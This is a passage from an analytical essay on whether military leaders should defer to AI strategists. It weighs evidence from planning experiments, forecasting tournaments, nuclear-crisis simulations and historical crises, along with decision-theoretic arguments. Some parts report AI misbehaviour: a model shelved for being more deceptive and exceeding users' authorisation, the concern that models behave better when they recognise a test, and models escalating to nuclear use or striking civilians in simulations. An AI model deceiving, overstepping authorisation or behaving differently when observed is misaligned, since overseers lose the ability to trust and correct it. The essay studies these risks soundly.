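People often override algorithms in the wrong cases. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) reviews studies in which people were typically wrong about when to depart from an algorithm, though it also cites an evaluation in which staff using a family screening tool overrode many of its errors. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) notes that people often misjudge when to override even when they have information the algorithm lacks. In research by Sele and Chugunova, cited in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), human monitors were less likely to intervene on the least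 accurate recommendations.

*Man and machine* (2026) describes a study of 62 judges, some of whom outperformed the algorithm that advised them on releasing defendants. These judges seem to have been better at picking out what mattered in the additional information they had. The judges who did worse than the algorithm were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which predicts little about misconduct before trial. The sample is small, and releasing defendants differs from making military strategy. Still, a leader who wants to override an AI strategist should be able to point to something about the situation, such as a failed data feed, that would have worried her whatever plan the system had recommended. Her dislike of the plan doesn't count, because she dislikes the AI's surprising plans whether they are good or bad.

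### Planning well and pursuing the leader's goal

So far, "right" has meant right by the leader's own standards. An AI strategist might plan extremely well while pursuing something slightly different from what she wants. *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* illustrates the difference with an anti-radiation missile, which destroys the strongest radio source in its field of view but generally cannot tell a military transmitter from a civilian one. If someone fires it where there are both, it may hit the civilian one while working exactly as designed. The article concludes that one should judge a system's reliability for a particular task, setting and user.

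The missile's aim is at least easy to state, but an AI strategist's aim depends on what its developers trained it to achieve. Suppose developers train a system on war games in which umpires award points for ground taken within 30 days. It may learn to take ground quickly in a way that exhausts the army by day 40. If every game ended on day 30, its record would be excellent and would not show the problem.

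Greater ability makes such a mismatch more dangerous. A weak planner with the wrong aim will often produce plans that any staff officer can see are bad, but a strong one will produce plans that work. A commander who has learned that its strange recommendations usually turn out well may then stop asking what they are for. For premise 4, the leader therefore needs evidence that the system is able and that it uses its ability to pursue the goal she gave it, with the weights she gave it.

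This second kind of evidence may be easier to get in one respect, because it does not always require a real enemy. The army could describe the same situation to the system twice, doubling the weight on soldiers' lives the second time. The system's own estimate of expected deaths should then stay the same or fall. If it rises, something is wrong, whatever the enemy would have done. The army could repeat such checks thousands of times with different goals and situations. These checks could expose a mismatch but could not rule one out, because the system might follow its instructions in every situation tested and depart from them in one the testers missed. The system's estimates could also be wrong.

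This is much less of a problem with remotely piloted drones, because the pilot who decides when to fire can be told the mission's purpose and asked whether he understands it.

### Generals with thin records

Armies also appoint human generals on thin evidence, so a defender of the argument could say it is unfair to demand more of an AI. During the Second World War, the physicist Enrico Fermi asked General Leslie Groves, the head of the American atomic bomb project, what made a general great. Groves said that a great general was one who had won five battles in a row, and that about three generals in a hundred were great. Fermi pointed out that if every battle were a coin toss, one general in 32, or about three in a hundred, would win five in a row.

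*Theory of aces*, by Simkin and Roychowdhury, retells this story and looks for the same effect in the records of German fighter pilots in the First World War. Manfred von Richthofen, the most successful, had 80 credited victories. German pilots as a whole had 6,759 victories and 810 defeats, so they lost about 10.7 per cent of recorded engagements. At that rate, a pilot had about a 1 in 8,500 chance of winning 80 in a row. But there were 2,894 pilots, so the chance that at least one would do so by luck alone was about 29 per cent. Using a more detailed model, Simkin and Roychowdhury estimate that Richthofen was probably only in the top 27 per cent for skill.

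Skill did matter. Pilots lost about a quarter of their first recorded fights, while those who had survived many fights lost much less often, either because the weaker pilots had died or because the survivors had learned. But pilots' scores were still a poor guide to who was best, even though they had far more fights than any general has campaigns.

The record gives little reason to expect armies to correct their mistakes by removing bad generals. Task & Purpose's *The One Lesson On Leadership That The Military Needs To Embrace* (2015) reports the journalist Tom Ricks's finding that, of the hundreds of generals the US Army sent to Iraq and Afghanistan, it relieved none for ineffectiveness in combat. Judging generals by results can also change how they fight. *Rulers and Generals* presents a formal model in which generals who expect severe punishment if they lose their command may ignore information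 about whether to attack. An AI system has no career to protect, but the company that sells it has an interest in how its record looks.

Superiors have other evidence about generals. *How Organizational Leaders Assess Subordinates* (Wagstaff, 2017) examines when leaders can use information from some subordinates to assess others. A general's colleagues have watched her work for decades, and armies have long experience of how people fail under pressure. Nobody has comparable experience of AI strategists, but an army can give an AI system the same problem a thousand times with small changes, which it could never do with a general.

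The comparison does lower the standard of proof, for both the AI and the human leader. Somebody has to command, so a ministry may appoint the general whom the evidence favours, even slightly, without proof that she is the best. Similarly, a leader choosing between her own plan and the AI's cannot reject the AI's merely because its superiority is unproven, since her own is unproven too. A limited record is also not enough to show that she wrongs her soldiers by following her own plan. If the AI's record is equally limited and nothing else favours its plan, premise 4 fails and she may follow her own judgment.

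A ministry that wanted better evidence could record its generals' and its AI system's predictions before each operation, including what the enemy would do and how many soldiers the ministry would lose. After a few years, comparing these predictions with events would show whose deserved more trust, though not how the rejected plans would have turned out.

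## What tests of AI planning and crisis decisions have found

Until a ministry has kept such a record for several years, the main evidence will come from experiments. An experiment could support deferring to an AI system only if it compared the system's plans with human ones, both for success and for danger to soldiers. Tests of small, well-defined tasks come closest to making that comparison. Researchers have mostly tested language models, which learn from huge amounts of text and answer in writing.

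### Planning an air battle

In 2025 the US Air Force ran a series of experiments in Las Vegas called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed, accuracy* (Henley, 2025) reports that in the second experiment, machines made recommendations in less than ten seconds and generated 30 times more options than teams of people working alone. The Royal Australian Air Force, in a notice with the same title, described the recommendations as "comparably accurate", so the machines' advantage was in speed and the number of options.

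The third experiment, in September, found a difference in quality as well. Six industry teams and one Air Force team brought software that generates courses of action, the candidate plans that a military staff puts before its commander. A plan might set out how a bomber should approach its target and what refuelling and surveillance it needs. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that people typically took about 19 minutes to produce their options, and that only 48 per cent of these were viable and tactically valid. The software took less than a minute, and 97 per cent of the best tool's options met that standard.

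If a unit under fire has to move within five minutes, such software may offer the only worked-out plan there is.

The 97 per cent figure is for the best tool, whereas the 48 per cent is for people in general. As an illustration, if seven tools each offered 30 plans and all produced viable plans 85 per cent of the time, the best of them would typically score about 28 out of 30, or 93 per cent, by luck alone. Luck could have inflated the result, but it could hardly explain a gap of 49 percentage points. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026) reports that Air Force training does not typically cover this sort of scenario, so people might do better on problems they have practised. The simulation also could not fully handle weather, so human operators had to announce closed airfields and delays.

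The main limitation for the argument about soldiers' lives is that the published percentages do not measure how many people a plan would get killed. A viable plan is only one that could work, and two viable plans may differ greatly in the deaths they cause. An air force could measure this by having an opposing team fight against both kinds of plan and counting the simulated losses.

The experiment also tested how well software generates options, not whether a commander should accept its choice among them. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part, told Henley that some of the outputs were "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point. A commander who ignored such a tool when her staff was struggling might well be failing her soldiers. But she could use it without deferring to it, by improving on its options and choosing among them herself.

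### Working out what the problem is

Before a military staff compares plans, it must work out what its orders require, what it knows, what it is assuming and what the commander will have to decide later. American doctrine calls this mission analysis. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 language models on this task, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. Each model read ten to twelve documents about an invented crisis and wrote a brief of up to 3,000 words. Planning experts wrote 1,257 pass-or-fail requirements across ten such crises, and another language model graded the briefs against them.

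In one crisis scenario, the president has declared a no-fly zone over the Cuban coast to protect civilians and has also asked for regime-change plans, to be used only on further orders. A good brief should keep the two tasks separate and point out that planning for regime change could discredit the effort to protect civilians. If a model merged the two, its account of the mission would be wrong before anyone had proposed a plan.

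The best model, Muse Spark 1.3, got 62 per cent of the items right. Across the models in the main comparison, briefs met 58 per cent of the requirements when a single document stated the answer, 49 per cent when the model had to combine several facts, and 33 per cent when it had to infer a judgment. The models did especially badly at identifying what information the commander would need (31 per cent) and which decisions lay ahead (38 per cent).

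About 60 per cent of the failures were omissions, and fewer than 2 per cent were classified as incorrect or unsupported statements. This should worry anyone thinking of deferring to such a system, because an omission is hard to see in a well-written brief. A staff officer can check a claim that the enemy has two brigades, but she may not notice that the brief never addresses whether an ally will allow overflights. The models also made three to five errors per brief that the experts had specifically listed as harmful, such as treating an uncertain attribution as confirmed. About two of these were critical.

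These scores do not show that language models are worse than human staffs, because Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues had no briefs written by people for comparison. A tired staff with a deadline might also miss many of the requirements. Four planners who graded a sample of the models' work agreed with one another only moderately, and the grading model agreed with the panel's majority at least as well. Researchers could fairly easily give the same documents to several headquarters staffs and have graders mark all the briefs without knowing who wrote them. Until someone does, a commander cannot use the 62 per cent to justify either following a model or ignoring it.

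### Winning forecasting tournaments

Forecasting allows better comparisons between AI and people, because both can answer the same questions before anyone knows the outcome. Metaculus (2026), which runs forecasting tournaments, said in February that its professional forecasters were still ahead of AI systems, but projected that AI could overtake them by mid-2027. On 5 September an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Other AI systems came second and fifth, and people came third and fourth. Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* also reports that AI took the top two places.

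A single tournament result could be a fluke, and *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026), by a forecaster who works with an AI company, compares recent tournament successes to exhibition results because they are less rigorous than direct contests. But the article also reports a July finding by the Forecasting Research Institute that AI systems had become statistically indistinguishable from skilled human forecasters on the institute's own set of questions. A leader who wants to know whether a neighbouring state will mobilise by December therefore has good reason to take a leading AI system's forecast about as seriously as an excellent human forecaster's. Such forecasts could also help with the separate factual questions a government should ask before going to war.

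Strategy depends more on conditional questions, such as whether the enemy will withdraw if a leader takes the port, or if she offers talks instead. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* recounts conversations with people at the Forecasting Research Institute, who had tested AI systems on conditional questions about a year earlier and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The experts expected gradual improvement but thought the systems were still worse at these questions than the best human forecasters.

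An accurate answer to a conditional question can still mislead a leader, because it may not show what her own action would cause. Suppose 100 governments are considering an offensive. Half face a weak enemy, against whom an offensive would succeed 80 per cent of the time, and half face a strong one, against whom it would succeed 20 per cent of the time. Many have good spies, so 40 of the governments facing a weak enemy attack, but only ten of those facing a strong one do. Of the 50 offensives, 34 succeed, or 68 per cent.

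An AI system could learn from this record and correctly forecast that an offensive ordered by a government has a 68 per cent chance of success. But a leader without good spies who attacks because of that forecast has only a 50 per cent chance. The other governments succeeded more often because they had information she lacks. Tournament questions about what will happen do not test whether a system avoids this mistake.

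### Simulated nuclear crises

Researchers have relied on simulations to study decisions about whether and how far to escalate. In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues found that several language models tended to escalate simple conflicts, as Payne (2026) recounts in *AI Arms and Influence*. In the same year, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China, and found that the models could be more aggressive than the experts. Those models are now old, but comparisons with experts remain rare.

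Payne had three newer models, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of two nuclear-armed states in 21 games. On each turn, both leaders announced what they intended to do and then secretly chose their actual move, from options that ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, meant for the battlefield, in 95 per cent of the games. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out nuclear war, and it did so once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, but only because the simulation sometimes replaced a player's choice with a more extreme one to represent accidents.

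The rules encouraged much of this. The side that escalated further on a given turn gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. A player that cared mainly about keeping people alive would often have lost. The win rates therefore cannot support premise 3, which requires lower risk to soldiers as well as success. The games also cannot show that a human leader would have done better, because Payne's games had no human players.

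Their most useful finding is how quickly a model's behaviour can change. Against the other two models, GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games without a deadline, mostly because it held back while its opponents escalated. It won six of its eight games with a deadline and was willing to use nuclear weapons to do so. In one, it built a reputation for restraint over 18 turns. On the last turn, Gemini noted this pattern and predicted a conventional attack, but GPT-5.2 ordered a series of tactical nuclear strikes, which the accident rule turned into all-out war. Payne acknowledges that the games with deadlines also had different scenarios, so the deadline may not explain the whole change. Even so, an army that had tested GPT-5.2 only in open-ended crises would have a misleading record of its behaviour.

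Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, removed the incentive to win. They asked eight models to recommend one of a few options in 151 scenarios, 76 of which were about escalation, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in 8 to 23 per cent of answers, depending on the model, and recommended actually using them in fewer than 2 per cent.

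This figure is far lower than Payne's 95 per cent partly because it counts individual choices, while Payne's counts whole games. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, with two players choosing each turn, or about 31 choices per game. If each choice had an independent 2 per cent chance of being nuclear use, about 47 per cent of games would include it. The rules of Payne's game probably account for much of the remaining gap. Small risks would add up in a similar way for a government that consulted an AI system throughout a long crisis.

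Jensen and colleagues also asked every question five times, with the options in random order. In the escalation scenarios, a model gave the same answer all five times for only 43 per cent of questions. For 24 per cent of questions, it recommended a nuclear option on some occasions and a non-nuclear one on others. This is a basic problem for deference, which requires a consistent recommendation to follow. A leader hardly wrongs her soldiers by rejecting the system's advice if asking again would have produced the opposite advice.

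She could ask 50 times and follow the most common answer, which would be more stable than a single reply. A nearly even split would at least show her that the system's answer was uncertain. But a stable answer can still be wrong. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent model on escalation, and it also recommended nuclear use most often.

The benchmark has no correct answers, because experts disagree sharply about such cases, and it includes no human answers for comparison. Its answer options also leave out much of what a real adviser would suggest. When the researchers repeated a small sample of questions and added "None of the above" as an option, the models chose it in 12 of 64 answers about escalation. They often proposed combining the listed options or attaching conditions to them.

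### When the instructions leave something out

Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, shows how much a model's advice can depend on the language in which a problem is written, which should not matter. Nine models advised an imaginary country, Alpha, on the last move of a contest with a neighbour without nuclear weapons. A nuclear strike would win at once, with no possibility of retaliation. The instructions said that Alpha's leaders expected to win, and did not mention civilians or morality. Touchent gave each model the problem in four languages, 30 times for each version. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a strike in two of those languages.

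| Alpha's position before the last move | English | Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| Losing badly | 97% | 90% |
| Level | 93% | 17% |
| Winning easily | 40% | 0% |

The language the model reasons in seems to matter more than the language of the question. In a further test of the case where Alpha was winning easily, Touchent told the model which language to reason in. Asked in English, it recommended a strike in 93 per cent of runs when reasoning in English and 37 per cent when reasoning in Japanese. Five of the other models recommended a strike in most runs in every language.

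No decent government would want advice to strike when it was about to win anyway, although the models that always gave this advice can be defended as following their instructions. The instructions did not say how much the lives of the other country's people mattered, and Claude Sonnet weighed them differently in different languages. A government that had specified this might have received more consistent advice, though Touchent did not test this. The result shows why an army should ask an AI strategist the same question in different forms before trusting it. Changing the language changes nothing about the enemy or the goal, so if the recommendation changes, the system is using values its user did not give it.

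Models also differ in how they treat civilians when nuclear weapons are not the issue. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) ran 90 simulated crises with GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1. All three broke the legal rule against attacking civilian objects. LLaMA-3.1 averaged 3.47 strikes on civilian targets per simulation, and Gemini-2.5 averaged 0.90. The models also accepted more civilian harm as a crisis went on. The average score for expected casualties rose from 16.5 in early turns to 27.7 in late ones.

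An army that picked LLaMA-3.1 over Gemini-2.5 because its plans won more often might therefore unknowingly put more civilians in danger. Strawser's principle does not permit commanders to protect soldiers in that way. Drinkall tested ordinary commercial models and does not claim to predict how a system adapted for military use would behave. Such a system might follow the law much more closely, but its developer would have to show that it does.

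Developers have replaced many of the models in these simulations, so the exact percentages may no longer hold. Newer models may escalate less or give steadier answers, but they need their own tests because better scores in mathematics or programming don't establish this.

### Good behaviour in a test

A system can also become more capable while its conduct gets worse. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that in September 2026 OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes went beyond what its users had authorised. It was also better at completing complex tasks, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. OpenAI's tests caught the deception and unauthorised actions, but a model that recognises a test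 may behave better in it than in real use. Models respond to how real a situation seems. When Touchent asked directly about using nuclear weapons, several models refused to answer, and all nine took part only when the question was presented as a move in an academic game. A simulation may therefore make a model look either more aggressive or safer than it would be in a war, and we cannot tell which from its score alone.

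## Large and irreversible consequences

Some decisions in war endanger many people besides the soldiers who carry them out. In such cases, a leader comparing an AI strategist's plan with her own must consider more than which plan would get fewer soldiers killed, because a tiny difference in the chance of catastrophe may outweigh everything else.

Such a difference can arise even when nobody is planning to use nuclear weapons. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, Lin assumes that nuclear war is much more likely to grow out of a conventional war than to start without one. He imagines an AI system with authority to attack satellites that provide targeting data for conventional weapons. If the same satellites also support the enemy's nuclear forces, the enemy might mistake their loss for the start of a much worse attack.

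### Four chances in a million

Suppose an AI strategist recommends an attack of this kind. The enemy's artillery cannot find the advancing troops without its satellites, so the AI's plan saves 400 soldiers compared with the leader's plan, which leaves the satellites alone. Suppose also that a nuclear war would kill 100 million people. If the attack raises the chance of nuclear war by *p*, it adds 100,000,000 × *p* expected deaths. This equals 400 when *p* is 4 in a million, so at any higher *p* the AI's plan is expected to cause more deaths than it prevents.

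A record of past success could hardly show that the added chance is below 4 in a million. By the 3/*n* rule, that would take about 750,000 cases without a failure, or 150,000 years at five international crises a year.

The same calculation can favour the AI. Suppose instead that the leader's plan attacks the satellites and the AI's plan hides the troops. If the AI's plan saves 400 soldiers and also lowers the chance of nuclear war by 4 in a million, it saves 800 expected lives, which doubles the case for deference. The leader could not confirm this reduction in risk from a track record either.

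The 400 soldiers' lives could settle the matter only if the unknown risks on the two sides balanced almost perfectly. Suppose the leader believes that following the AI would change the chance of nuclear war by 1 in 1,000, but is unsure whether the chance would rise or fall. If she thinks a rise is 50.2 per cent likely and a fall 49.8 per cent likely, the expected change is a rise of 0.004 × 0.001, or 4 in a million, which is enough to cancel the 400 lives. Nobody can judge such risks finely enough to tell 50.2 per cent from 50 per cent.

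The number of soldiers saved can therefore settle the choice only if neither plan could realistically lead to catastrophe, or if both could in the same way. Most military decisions meet this condition. For example, two routes for a supply convoy may differ in how many drivers die, but neither is likely to start a nuclear war.

Engineers can estimate how often a rare accident will happen by dividing it into steps and testing each one. Suppose a mistaken launch could occur only if three safeguards all failed, and each safeguard has passed all 300 of its tests, which suggests that it fails at most about once in 100 times. If the safeguards fail independently, all three will fail together at most about once in a million times. The army would need only 900 tests to reach this estimate, compared with about three million if it tested the three together. But if a single flaw disables all three once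 in 1,000 times, the true rate is about a thousand times higher than the estimate, and testing the safeguards separately might never reveal the flaw.

### One flaw in a hundred places

In a common-mode failure, one flaw makes many decisions go wrong together. Suppose 100 commanders each face one decision, and each has a 1 per cent chance of erring, independently of the others. The army could replace their judgment with an AI system that has a 0.5 per cent chance of erring, but if it errs, it gets all 100 decisions wrong.

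| | 100 commanders | One AI system in 100 places |
|---|---|---|
| Expected errors | 1 | 0.5 |
| Chance of at least one error | 63% | 0.5% |
| Chance that all 100 decisions are wrong | 1 in 10²⁰⁰ | 0.5% |

The AI halves the expected number of errors and makes it far more likely that nothing goes wrong. But it raises the chance of total failure from almost zero to 1 in 200.

Whether this is a good exchange depends on whether 100 errors at once do more harm than 100 separate errors. If each error kills ten people, the army can expect to lose ten lives with the commanders and five with the AI. An army can usually recover from one lost position, because units nearby can cover the gap. If it loses all 100 positions on the same night, it may lose the war. The AI's advantage disappears once a total failure causes 1,000 deaths beyond those at the individual positions, because a 0.005 chance of 1,000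 deaths adds five expected deaths, as many as the AI saved.

The comparison makes the commanders look safer than they are because it treats their errors as independent. Officers attend the same staff colleges and read the same intelligence reports. Before Blackett's unit examined the losses, Royal Navy doctrine favoured small convoys, so the same mistake endangered ships all over the Atlantic. If shared doctrine misled all 100 commanders once in 1,000 times, the AI's risk of total failure would be only about five times theirs. Still, identical copies of a program are likely to be more alike than officers are. An enemy who finds a flaw in one copy has found it in all of them and can wait for the best moment to exploit it, in which case the average error rate is a poor guide to the risk.

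Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, describes a related danger, that an error can spread from one AI system to others connected to it. For example, a program that misreads an image might pass the mistake to a second program that assesses threats, and that assessment might shape the options a third drafts. The programs need not share a flaw for this to happen, since the later ones can work as designed on the faulty input. Shanahan, a retired American general, warns that leaders making nuclear decisions may not know that AI has influenced what they see. He adds that people tend to trust machines too much, especially when under stress and short of time.

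Separate systems can also fail together because they receive the same false information. In November 1979 someone loaded a training tape into an operational American warning computer, which then reported a Soviet missile attack. Lin argues that an AI system combining all the sensor data would almost certainly have judged the attack to be real, because a realistic tape supplies the same data as a real attack. Ten different AI systems reading that data would probably all have made the same mistake.

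Lin concludes that somebody had to look outside the data. American officers did this within minutes by checking directly with the satellites and radar stations, which had detected nothing. An AI system connected to those stations could perhaps have made the same check. The incident therefore supports giving any person or system that assesses a warning an independent way to verify it. It gives less support to the idea that only a human can verify a warning.

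An army could reduce common-mode failure by using a second, unrelated AI system in half of its 100 places. Suppose the second system errs 0.8 per cent of the time, compared with 0.5 per cent for the first. Expected errors rise from 0.5 to 0.65, but if the two systems fail independently, the chance that all 100 places fail together falls from 1 in 200 to 1 in 25,000. The commanders who receive the second system get slightly worse advice, which puts their soldiers in slightly more danger from ordinary mistakes. The army may still be right to give it to them, because a disaster across the whole front would kill many of the same soldiers. As with convoys, somebody has to choose for the army as a whole, since no single commander can judge from her own sector how much risk the shared system creates.

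### Keeping options open

An irreversible decision can't be corrected when new information arrives. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, analysed this problem for the development of natural areas. A government that preserves a valley this year can still build a dam there next year, but if it floods the valley, it can't get the valley back after learning how valuable it was. The possibility of learning more is therefore a reason to wait, even for a government that doesn't mind taking risks. Economists call the benefit of waiting an option value.

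The same reasoning applies to an attack. Suppose a leader can attack a port today, and there is a 10 per cent chance that the enemy's ally will respond by entering the war. If the ally stays out, the attack will save 1,000 lives compared with never attacking, because it will shorten the war. If the ally joins in, the attack will lead to 5,000 more deaths. On average, attacking today saves 0.9 × 1,000 − 0.1 × 5,000 = 400 lives.

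Suppose the leader will learn within a week what the ally intends, but the enemy will use that week to strengthen the port, so a later attack will save 200 fewer lives. If she waits and then attacks only if the ally is staying out, she can expect to save 0.9 × 800, or 720 lives. That is 320 more than she can expect to save by attacking today, even though attacking today is better than never attacking.

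This advantage depends on learning something that could change her decision. If she will know no more in a week than she does now, waiting wastes 200 lives. If the enemy could strengthen the port enough that she would lose more than about 556 additional lives, she should attack today even though the information is coming. Waiting to keep options open may also leave a leader with none, for example if a surrounded garrison surrenders or winter blocks the only road.

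Option value therefore favours plans that can be corrected later, whether a person or an AI system made them. A good AI strategist would include waiting among its options, but a system trained on short war games may undervalue choices that matter only later. When a system recommends an irreversible action, a leader can reasonably ask what new information it predicts will arrive in the coming days, and whether it compared its plan with acting later.

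In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), the lawyer Cass Sunstein argues that when a harm would be irreversible and regulators don't know how likely or large it is, they should sometimes pay for an "option" to prevent it later. Armies do something similar when they hold back a reserve. A government that relies on an AI strategist might likewise keep paying a human staff to plan. If its officers stopped planning for ten years, the government would struggle to rebuild their skill in time for a crisis, so deferring to the AI could gradually become hard to reverse.

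### Guarding against the worst case

When a plan could end in catastrophe and nobody knows how likely that is, a cautious leader may want to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, instead of comparing average outcomes. Decision theorists call this rule maximin. Most of the time it is a poor rule. A person who always followed it would never cross a road to go to work, because being run over is worse than losing a job.

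The philosopher John Rawls argued that maximin is nevertheless rational under special conditions, and in 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner used those conditions to define when precaution makes sense. Steigleder, Graf Keyserlingk and Richter (2024), in *The Argument from Catastrophe in Climate Change*, discuss this approach and its limits. For a leader who is considering whether to reject an AI's plan, the main conditions are as follows:

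- She has no reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
- She cares relatively little about what she would gain beyond the worst result of the safe option.
- The worst result of the safe option is acceptable, and the worst result of the other is not.
- The feared outcomes are realistic.

The satellite attack meets the condition about probabilities reasonably well, because the leader may be confident that attacking is more dangerous than leaving the satellites alone but cannot say by how much. The attack also meets the condition about realism. Hopster explains that philosophers add this condition so that nobody has to take precautions against every imaginable catastrophe. It would rule out a commander's argument for rejecting a safer supply route because any order might somehow lead to nuclear war.

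The second condition is harder to meet, because the gain that the leader would give up is 400 lives. Rawls had in mind people who could do without the extra gain themselves, but the leader would be giving up other people's lives. The duty to spare soldiers unnecessary risk exists because she may not treat those lives as a small gain, even if a defender of precaution could say that 400 is very little beside 100 million. She might still be right to give them up, but she would have to justify this by weighing them against the danger, which maximin is supposed to make unnecessary.

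Steigleder and colleagues object to precautionary arguments about climate policy on similar grounds. In those arguments, the choice is between risking catastrophe and taking precautions at an acceptable cost. But nobody knows in enough detail how a decarbonised world energy system would work, and the precautions may themselves carry serious or even catastrophic risks. If both taking and not taking them are dangerous, a government has to compare the risks of each.

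Clarke likewise thinks Gardiner's version applies to a much narrower range of cases than advocates of strong precaution usually have in mind. Another critic doubts that a single rule can capture precaution, and *There is no core to precaution* (2009) instead offers a handful of practices drawn from navigation. A captain in fog, for instance, might slow down, post a lookout and stay farther from the rocks, without calculating which course has the least bad worst case. This seems closer to how a sensible headquarters would treat a plan it did not fully trust.

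Whether the leader's own plan is safe in the sense that maximin needs depends on how well people have managed nuclear crises.

### Two nuclear crises under human control

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, the Soviet satellite warning system signalled that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty at the warning centre near Moscow, had minutes to decide what to tell his superiors. He reported a false alarm. The satellite system was new and he did not fully trust it, ground radar had not confirmed the launches, and he had learned to expect that a real American attack would involve far more than five missiles. He was right, as the system had registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as the flames of rockets.

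The case is a good reason to distrust an automatic warning, but it is weaker evidence against an AI strategist, because much of Petrov's reasoning could be written down. Suppose the chance of a real attack on any given night was 1 in 100,000, and the satellites would always detect one but also gave a false alarm one night in 1,000. False alarms would then outnumber real attacks by 100 to 1, so an alarm would have only about a 1 per cent chance of being genuine, even before anyone considered how few missiles had been reported. An AI system built only to recognise what an attack looks like might have accepted the warning. One that also considered how rare attacks are could have rejected it whoever was on duty, whereas a less sceptical officer than Petrov might have passed it on as genuine.

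People created the danger in the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, secretly sent nuclear missiles to Cuba. When American aircraft photographed the sites, President Kennedy's military chiefs urged him to bomb them and then invade. The chiefs did not know that Soviet forces on the island already had nuclear warheads for short-range weapons, which those forces might have used against an invasion. On 27 October American ships dropped practice depth charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to the surface. By one crew member's account, its captain had lost contact with Moscow, thought war might have begun and ordered his crew to prepare a nuclear torpedo, before other officers talked him out of using it.

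Kennedy rejected the advice to bomb and ordered a naval blockade. He could still bomb the missile sites if the blockade failed, but he could not have undone an air strike. The delay let Soviet crews finish work on the missiles, but it also gave Kennedy and Khrushchev time to exchange letters and reach an agreement. This is probably the best historical argument for letting leaders override expert advice, although nobody knows whether a capable AI strategist would have recommended the air strike or the blockade.

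The crisis is also evidence that human control is not a safe default. Kennedy later put the odds of war at between one in three and even. Nobody can check that estimate, but the true figure may well have been thousands of times higher than 4 in a million. The absence of a nuclear war so far does not show that the risk is low. Rival states have had nuclear weapons since 1949, and if each year counts as one test, 77 years without a nuclear war are consistent with an annual probability of up to about 4 per cent.

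Suppose human leaders in a crisis like this one ran only a 1 in 100 risk of nuclear war. An AI strategist that reduced the risk by a tenth would lower the chance of war by 1 in 1,000 and save 100,000 lives in expectation, 250 times as many as the 400 soldiers. It would be extremely dangerous for a leader with good evidence of such a reduction to refuse the AI's advice because nuclear decisions seemed too important for a machine.

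Nobody has such evidence, and the simulated nuclear crises give some reason to fear that particular models would raise the risk. Shanahan accepts that humans "are and will forever remain highly fallible", but denies that this always makes AI the right answer. His main reason is that machines lack common sense, causal reasoning and moral judgment. Better systems could weaken this argument to the extent that it is about how well machines decide.

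In a crisis of this kind, maximin gives the leader no reason to favor her own judgment over the AI's, or the AI's over her own, because the worst result of following either is nuclear war. Maximin can help her decide only if one option has no realistic path to nuclear war. A conventional operation that stays well away from the enemy's nuclear forces may be such an option, and if it is, she has a strong reason to prefer it.

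One could still favour human control because its risks are better known. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes two reasons to focus on bad outcomes. One is ambiguity aversion, which means deciding as if probabilities were unfavourable when one cannot state them precisely. The other is to give worse outcomes extra weight even when their probabilities are known. Ambiguity aversion somewhat favours human leaders, since they have decades of experience with nuclear crises and AI strategists have none. But that experience is consistent with a very wide range of probabilities of nuclear war. Giving extra weight to bad outcomes favours whichever option makes nuclear war less likely, so it does not settle whether humans or AI should decide.

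An override can also be the irreversible step. Suppose that in a repeat of 1983, an AI system classifies the alarm as false and recommends waiting for radar, but the leader distrusts it and launches her missiles. She has exercised human control, but she can't undo the launch. If the system had recommended launching and she had overridden it to wait, she could still have changed her mind, at least until her own missiles were hit. A leader therefore needs less evidence to override the AI when doing so keeps her options open than when it commits her to a step she can't reverse. This difference disappears when waiting is also irreversible, for example because the enemy's ceasefire offer expires at midnight.

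### Whether catastrophe should always come first

In *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, Huemer (2010) shows why rules fail if they treat one kind of reason as outweighing any amount of another. He asks what such rules require when nobody is certain which actions the stronger reason forbids. The simplest way to take account of catastrophe would be a rule of this kind, under which no number of soldiers' lives could justify any risk of destroying a society.

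If the rule forbids any action that might cause a catastrophe, it forbids every action. For example, moving troops towards the border of a nuclear-armed state might start a nuclear war, but so might withdrawing them. But the rule will never apply if it requires certainty that a catastrophe will follow. The obvious compromise is to forbid actions whose chance of causing a catastrophe is above a threshold, such as 1 in a million. A leader may then weigh smaller risks against soldiers' lives, but may not take a larger one for any reason.

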